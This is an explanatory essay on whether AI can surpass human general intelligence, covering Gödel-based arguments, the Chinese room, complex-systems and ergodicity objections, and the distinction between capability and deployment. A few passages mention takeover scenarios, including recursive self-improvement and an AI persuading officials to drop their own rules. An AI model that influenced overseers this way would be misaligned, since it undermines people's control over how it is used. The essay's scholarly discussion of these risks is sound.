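# Whether AI Can Surpass Human General Intelligence, and the Case for Focusing on Deployment

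## Two separate questions: what AI can do and how people use it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do things that would otherwise take human thought and to the field that builds them. Since the first electronic computers, people have argued over whether such a system could one day match or exceed human intelligence in general, not just at a single task such as chess. Some philosophers and mathematicians think this is impossible. Other people, including the heads of the largest AI companies, expect it within a few years. A separate argument is about whether AI's benefits and dangers come from what the systems can do or from the jobs, powers and supervision people give them. Public debate often treats the two questions as one, though a person can answer either without answering the other.

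The worry that machines might overtake people is nearly as old as the computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He thought people might keep such machines in check by cutting the power at the right moment, but would still feel humbled as a species. He called the danger remote but not astronomically remote. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea from Turing through the "ultraintelligent machine" that I. J. Good described in 1965 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Wilks severely criticizes.

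### Capability and deployment

Turing's talk also contains an early version of the distinction between what a machine can do and what people do with it. Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951, when a mathematician planned every step of a calculation in advance, but he denied that computers had to be used this way.

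A system's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Deployment means putting the system to use, including how much authority people give it, what data they let it access and how much oversight they keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts a developer's internal use as deployment, so a company that uses a new model for its own research has deployed it, even if no customer has seen it.

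Software engineering shows how far a model's capability can differ from the results people get with it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call language models very effective for programming when people carefully review the output. They also complain that generated code raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages once companies deploy it, citing Amazon's outages of March 2026. The same model may produce either result, depending on whether a competent engineer reads the code before it goes live.

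### How current systems work

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a large language model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict what comes next. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to make the right continuation a little more likely. The network picks up grammar, facts and common patterns of argument over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers give the model good answers to imitate and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work, they reward correct answers.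 Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on hard problems but takes more computing power at every use.

An agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Developers build agents by adding software around a model so that it can plan and act over many steps. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks work better for verifiable tasks, where success can be checked easily and unambiguously, than for open-ended ones, which take judgement to assess. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described AI performance as "jagged", meaning excellent on some difficult problems and poor on some easy ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. They also found that benchmark scores often overstate a system's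 practical usefulness, because the tests leave out the complications of real work.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes two results in a long list of what AI had done by December 2026. It had constructed a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can blow up in finite time, and it had moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Open-ended research has proved harder for AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously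 rejected papers written by leading AI agents.

### General intelligence, and three ways to surpass it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. How wide is a matter of dispute. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed the broadest measure available. It scores an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. In symbols, an agent π scores

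$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where μ runs over all computable environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit in the description halves the environment's weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Its use is conceptual. It makes intelligence a matter of degree, and Genewein and colleagues rely on it to talk about higher and lower levels without having to fix a precise threshold for any of them.

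By such a broad standard, humans may not count as very general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Instead of generality, they would aim for specialised systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Both definitions require breadth because, as Wilks notes of Bostrom's phrase "many very general cognitive domains", machines have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic. Some writers use the terms differently. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) applies "AGI" to a hypothetical agent far beyond the most gifted human minds, which most other writers would call a superintelligence.

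Even with the terms fixed, "surpassing human intelligence" has at least three meanings, depending on which humans the machine has to beat.

The human in the comparison may be a typical person. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They point out that existing models already outperform people in many respects, so the first system to reach the median everywhere will be far above it on many tasks.

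A harder test is whether an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues call a system that passes this test "Top-Expert-Dominating AI". No human comes close, since the best surgeon alive is not also the best tax lawyer. A program such as AlphaGo doesn't either, because it could only play the board game Go, though it beat the world's leading players.

The hardest standard for AI to beat is humanity working through its institutions. Large organisations design airliners and test vaccines by dividing labour, keeping written records and using tools accumulated over decades. Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard in their definition of artificial superintelligence. The machine must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.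 The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools let people do more, which keeps raising the human standard. Without a cut-off date, the experts could also pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. A group of that size is comparable to a research field or a large corporation, which is well short of humanity as a whole.

A machine that cannot match a typical person at everything cannot outdo a whole research field at everything either. But a machine could match a typical person at everything and still be a mediocre researcher by the standards of any laboratory. Anyone who offers a forecast or a proof of impossibility therefore has to say whether they are comparing the machine with a typical person or with a whole research field.

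### In principle and in practice

"Cannot", like "surpass", needs a careful definition. A feat can be impossible in principle, because logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, or in practice, because people are unable to obtain the methods and resources it would take.

Turing separated the question of whether a computer could imitate a brain in principle from the practical obstacles to making one do so. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, given the right program. So if the brain is a sort of machine, and if calculation could in principle predict its behaviour, a computer could imitate a brain. He admitted that both assumptions were open to challenge, and mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied the second because of quantum mechanics. In practice, Turing thought the computer would need at least a hundred times the storage of the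 machine then running at Manchester, and nobody knew what program to write. He compared the programmer to someone on a desert island who has to write a treatise on family life on Mars, with too little paper and no idea what to write. Computers now have far more storage than he thought necessary. Much of the current disagreement is about whether training on data can produce the right program.

According to the publisher's summary of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, which sounds like impossibility in principle. Their 2026 paper is more specific. They accept that a computer could run an adequate model of the brain, but deny that anyone can ever obtain one. The familiar reply that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical things does not refute this position, though a working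 AGI would.

### Four combinations of views

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to identify the premises behind opinions about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. On whether AI threatens human survival, opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be their real ones. Still, the finding helps explain much of the dispute over AI risk. People hold separate beliefs about how capable AI will become and what would follow from that capability, and they combine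 these beliefs in at least four ways.

Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, argue that AGI will never exist and that nobody therefore need fear machine rule. Their conclusion holds only for that fear, since a machine with no prospect of general intelligence can still bring down a company's servers. Sublime starts from a weaker but related premise, that today's neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, but is alarmed by the limitations and uses of existing systems and by the lack of rules for them.

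The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought superior machines were possible in principle but a long way off. Philosophy Break quotes him calling the task "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult than the cheerleaders have claimed". In *The Singularity* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, he argued that talk of a machine takeover distracts from the nearer danger that people will give machines authority far beyond their competence.

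Kapoor and colleagues share Dennett's interest in what people do with AI but not his doubts about its progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They chart opinion on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between the technology and its results. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both and think too few people share that position. They note that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics are together in another corner of the chart, where people expect superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck.

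The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI changes the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. The resulting systems could help their owners past the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is the one place where an answer about capability might also settle the question of deployment, because a system that could persuade officials to drop their own rules could influence how people used it. The group therefore wants to limit capability, and in July 2026 it called for delaying the development of superintelligence until 2040, as Axios'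 *First look* (2026) reported.

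## Arguments from logic and understanding: Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

A proof that human-level AI is impossible in principle would make forecasting the technology unnecessary, because no amount of computing power would help. The two best-known attempts at such a proof are decades old and apply to any computer program. The first is that Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that minds can do something no computer can. The second is that the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man in a locked room, shows that running a program is never enough for understanding. Both still come up in debates about current systems. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025), for example, discusses them while arguing that AGI cannot emerge from today's neural networks.

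### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can check whether a proof obeys them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. In his first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable.

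Gödel also showed how to construct such a statement. For any suitable system S, his method produces a sentence about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, because S can do enough arithmetic to verify its own proofs. But that is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, therefore, it cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

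The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that G is unprovable only in S. Some other system can always prove it, if only by adopting G as an axiom. Gödel's second theorem, which also matters for what follows, is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. His argument has five steps:

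1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms, its operations are the rules of inference, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.
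5. The same reasoning works against any other machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine at all.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't answer the argument, because it produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because some finite rule has to generate the endless list, and the system with that rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which the mechanist first names a specific machine and the critic then finds something it can't do.

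The argument breaks down at step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent. A machine running S can prove this conditional too, provided S includes slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs. The machine cannot prove G because it cannot prove that S is consistent, but a person cannot establish G either without some independent way of knowing that S is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now the standard response, and there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

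People are not reliable judges of consistency. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the founders of the theory of computation, suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to a system Church had devised. The logicians Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent. Church had missed the inconsistency even though he had written the system down in full. A formal system that captured everything a human mathematician can do would be far harder to inspect.

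Lucas knew of the objection and spent much of his paper on it. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but argued that they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This shows at most that people are not machines of that kind. Someone whose beliefs contained a contradiction that nobody had yet found would behave just as sensibly, and Lucas himself mentions that common-sense ideas about sets turned out to be inconsistent. He also argued that a mind, unlike a machine, may assert its own consistency on informal grounds. But a programmer could give a machine the working assumption that it is consistent, separate from the theorems it proves. Anyone who counts the human's assertion as knowledge but not the machine's is already assuming that minds are not machines.

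### Other replies, and Gödel's own view

Turing (1950) answered a version of the argument before Lucas published it. He accepted that every computer must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but noted that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He also thought people should not attach much importance to finding a question that a machine can't answer correctly. They often give wrong answers themselves, and even if they outdo one machine, another might be cleverer than they are.

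Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. That is a fair defence, but it limits what his argument could show about AI surpassing people. He conceded that a machine might do much better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and called the question it could not answer niggling, even trivial. AI systems have already produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and Lucas's argument, even if sound, would not have ruled them out.

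In another reply, C. H. Whiteley (1962) applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. This suggests that having trouble with self-referring sentences doesn't show that something is a machine.

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a thorough understanding of the system, and the system that describes a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help write the sentence. But they would still have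 to establish that the system was consistent.

Gödel had reached a similar position in a 1951 lecture. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out his reasoning in terms of three collections of mathematical statements. F contains what a given formal system can prove, K what an idealised human mind can prove, and T what is true. Gödel's result about the mind is

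$$K(F \subseteq T) \rightarrow F \neq K$$

where K followed by brackets means that the mind can prove the statement inside them. In words, if people can prove that everything in F is true, then F falls short of what people can prove. It remains possible that some system matches the human mind exactly, as long as people can never prove that system correct.

Gödel therefore concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. Koellner then supposes, in Lucas's favour, that the idealised mind knows every basic truth of logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Even then, results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that nobody can derive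 that the mind is not a machine.

### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and strengthened it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The newer version tries to avoid the problem of inspecting an unfamiliar system from outside. Suppose, Penrose begins, that some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But if I am F, my reasoning under that assumption is the reasoning of F′, so F′ can prove the sentence after all. This contradiction, he concludes, means that no formal system captures my reasoning.

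This version is more ingenious than Lucas's, but it still requires a person to know that their own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this the weakest step, and has tried to show that the claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the person is a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that real mathematicians don't behave like sound systems. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Percy Heawood didn't find the error until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only the truths they regard as "unassailable" count. McDermott found this too vague. Another problem with the reply is that mathematicians would have to know that nothing they consider unassailable will ever turn out to be false.

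If human thought is not computable, Penrose reasoned, it must depend on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, and the known laws of physics don't seem to supply any. He therefore looked to a future theory of quantum physics, and suggested that the relevant processes take place in microtubules, tiny protein structures inside cells. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Stanley Klein argued that quantum effects would be hard to find in the brain because it is warm and its proteins are floppy. Chalmers asked why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation does. Critics also note that without the argument from Gödel, Penrose gives little reason to accept the physics. Even if he were right, he would have ruled out only ordinary computers, since engineers who understood the new physics might build a machine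 that used it.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In a lecture in 1947, which Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* records, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a precise result in the same spirit. They use Gödel's and Turing's mathematics but do not claim, as Lucas and Penrose did, that people can outdo every machine. Their subject is an AI system that may either answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties such a system might have:

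- It is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- It is **trusted** by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proof, on testing or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- It is **human-level** if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three.

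One example is checking whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose an AI system, A, always eventually answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know". Someone could then write a program, P, that starts by running A on the question of whether P stops. P then loops forever if A answers "stops", and stops if A gives either of the other answers.

If A answers "stops", P runs forever, and if A answers "runs forever", P stops, so both answers are wrong. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know", in which case P stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that P stops, which A cannot do, so A is not human-level.

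The people succeed only because they trust A to be accurate. Without that trust, they could not rule out that A wrongly answers "stops" and sends P into its loop, so their proof would be incomplete. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could solve the problem the same way. Developers could also improve A so that it handles P, but there would be another program that the improved version could not handle. The theorem therefore limits which properties one system can combine, but it does not set a general limit on how capable machines can become.

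The definition of "human-level" is also extremely strict, because failing a single problem disqualifies a system. No individual mathematician would pass, since nobody can prove everything others have proved. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the result as a worst case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The trade-off could still matter to anyone who wants a trusted AI to certify other software. Under mild conditions, the theorem also covers checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Accepting probabilities instead of certain answers does not help much. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a system whose probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones must still abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

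### The Chinese room

Lucas and Penrose tried to find a task that a machine must fail. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) granted that a machine might succeed but denied that success would amount to understanding. He had in mind programs like Roger Schank's at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, Schank's program could infer that he didn't eat it, though the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

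Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises them by shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside are sending in stories and questions and reading what he passes out as answers. He becomes so quick, and the rules are so good, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

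The most common response is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

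Defenders of the reply can say that the man's head now holds two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that questioning the first in English reveals nothing about the second. Searle found this absurd. He argued that the supposed Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which, and that if this counts as understanding, a stomach might understand too, since digestion can also be described as information processing. The stomach is a good challenge, because anyone who credits a program with understanding should be able to explain why a stomach has none. But Searle accused his opponents of begging the question, and his own description of the Chinese system also assumes the point in dispute. To answer any question about the restaurant, the rules must somehow track who ordered what, whether it was burnt and who paid. The two sides disagree about whether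 tracking all this, in a sufficiently rich way, is what understanding consists of.

The Chinese room argument would not rule out artificial minds even if it worked. Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because human beings are machines of a kind, and he thought an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that running the right program is enough to produce thought. For the same reason, he denied that a computer simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese.

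Searle's argument sets no limit on performance, even if he was right about understanding. He stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and nothing in the thought experiment prevents them from being better. If the rulebook led the man to write a correct proof of a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove, mathematicians outside the room could check the proof and use it, even though he did not understand it. General intelligence and superintelligence are defined by what a system can learn and do, so a machine could have either without understanding in Searle's sense.

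A critic might reply that a machine without understanding will eventually fail at something unfamiliar. That may be true of particular systems, but it is a prediction about behaviour, which people can test by giving those systems unfamiliar problems. The Chinese room cannot support this prediction, because Searle's argument assumes that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native Chinese speaker's.

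## Arguments from mathematics: complex systems and the difficulty of learning

Searle's argument sets no limit on a machine's performance, so anyone who thinks machines will fail at unfamiliar problems needs a different argument. Two groups of researchers have tried to find one in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of the kind of system that produces human intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no learning method could find a human-like program in a feasible amount of time, even with perfect data. Both groups grant that a computer could run such a program but deny that anyone will ever get one. Their arguments therefore concern what is possible in practice, although both groups present their conclusions as mathematical.

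### Why complex systems resist modelling

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build an AGI, which they take to need intelligence at least comparable to a person's. They claim that the only way to engineer such intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system. To do that, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build such a model because the neurocognitive system is a complex system, and complex systems can't be modelled in this way.

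They apply this argument well below the human level, saying that engineers will never build a machine that matches the general cognitive performance of a crow. They also use it against the idea of machines that design ever cleverer machines. They argue that a machine trying to build its successor would need people's help at first, and that only an AGI could communicate persuasively enough to get it.

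"Complex" is a technical term in this argument. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of a "logic system". In a complex system, the parts affect one another, the system never settles into equilibrium, its behaviour depends on context, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. All organisms are complex systems under this definition, and so are turbulent fluids. On this view, faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model and people don't have one for complex systems.

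### Ergodicity

The formal part of the argument depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time,

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average of X along a single history, and E[X] is its average across all the histories that could have happened. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so someone who tracked one molecule for long enough would learn how all of them are distributed. Heating or shaking the bottle destroys this property.

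They borrow a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Spread over two rounds, this is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

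Suppose everyone starts with 100 dollars. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. The average is 110.25 dollars, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is more than 13,000 dollars, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few enormous fortunes keep the average up, so the average across players is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player over time.

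Machine learning also relies on averages. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples, and developers use that figure to estimate its average error in use. The estimate is reliable only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems that keep producing situations unlike those in any past sample. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's payments may not catch a fraud that someone invents next year.

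Landgrebe and Smith are right that no such guarantee exists, but a system may still work without one, and they need to show that it must fail. Non-ergodicity alone does not show this. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of code simulate it perfectly, and anyone who knows the two multipliers can work out what a typical player should expect. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which they think lack its regular, recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on how many usable patterns human behaviour and its surroundings contain. They concede that there are some, since they describe language models as workable partial models of mostly correct syntax. The definition of ergodicity does not determine how much further such models can be extended.

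### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

Supporters of AGI sometimes answer with a theorem about neural networks. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, as long as the inputs stay within a fixed, bounded range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some large enough network can therefore produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right network. They add that the range of real inputs is not fixed, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function at all. These criticisms are fair when applied to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that AGI is coming.

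A more ambitious answer comes from physics. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim about nature, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. If the brain is a finite physical system, a universal quantum computer could simulate it, and a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does.

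Landgrebe and Smith answered this in October 2026. They are strict materialists, so they don't claim that the mind has a non-physical part. They point out that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Their more important objection is that a simulation needs the equations for the particular system and its exact starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings it constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has the equations or could measure the starting state, so the principle is compatible with their position.

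The objection shows that we can't infer "people will build it" from "physics allows it". It matters much less to AI developers, because none of them plan to measure 10²⁶ particles.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. But each person's brain also has only a single history, and people are intelligent without fully predicting their environment. A faithful simulation of one capable adult, connected to cameras and a keyboard, would have that adult's general intelligence.

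### Matching what a brain does without copying it

William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) rejects the premise that engineers have to emulate the brain. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, was responding to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He distinguishes between emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal steps, and simulating it, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. He argues that AGI needs only simulation. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can reach the moon only by ladder, that no ladder is long enough, and that the trip is therefore impossible.

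Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that they considered strategies that avoid emulating human intelligence and rejected them. They also define emulation as imitating behaviour, which is looser than Rapaport's definition. Under their definition, they still have to show that no obtainable model could behave as intelligently as a person, and a model can behave well without being complete. If emulation instead meant copying the brain's internal workings, an engineer might not need it.

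Much therefore depends on how good the model has to be. In the passages that Rapaport quotes, the book requires an AGI that acts in natural environments to make exact predictions, and requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. People don't meet these standards. Human drivers crash, and someone under pressure may miss a pun or misread a cry for help. A self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. Human intelligence also varies widely, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

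Rapaport goes further and argues that models have to be incomplete to be useful. A map that showed everything would be as hard to use as the territory. He cites the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that thinking and computation both work by ignoring most of the world, since anyone who attended to all of it could not act. Engineers also build things they cannot model completely. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of systems beyond exact mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers.

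Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution. They say they mean the third, and give as an example the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport objects that they offer no comparable proof about complex systems. In his terms, they assert a "logical cannot" but support it with an "epistemic cannot", which means only that nobody currently knows how to do it.

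They support the stronger claim mainly by arguing that modelling complex systems would take discoveries even more far-reaching than Newton's and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought nobody would ever make such discoveries. Rapaport replies that people before Newton could have said the same about the physics that calculus later made possible. He also notes that a textbook the book relies on for its account of complex systems describes them as algorithmic. He rejects the book's comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would violate well-established physical laws, but nobody has identified a law that AGI would violate.

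In 2023, Rapaport thought that programs like ChatGPT did not really understand anything, and that statistical learning would have to be combined with other methods, such as explicit rules for common sense. He concludes only that the book does not prove that such a combination must fail. He also observes that an AGI that couldn't understand a pun might still rule the world, so a machine could be dangerous even if it fell short of people in some respects.

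### People learn from a limited past too

The problem of changing conditions applies to people as well as machines. A person learns from one short life and from what others have recorded, then faces situations nobody has met before. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the human brain can react adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and say this is what intelligence is.

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a person then learns for years before they can hold a job. All of that preparation comes from the past. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they have to accept that at least one physical system, shaped by finite experience, copes with a changing world. A changing world therefore doesn't rule out such a system. They need to identify something about computers, or about training, that prevents a machine from doing the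 same.

Landgrebe and Smith could say that evolution produced brains without a mathematical model, whereas a computer can do nothing without one. But the developers of a neural network don't write down a model of intelligence either. They set up the training, and often cannot explain how the resulting network works. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this process produces what they call implicit models, but they are confident that none will stay reliable as conditions keep changing.

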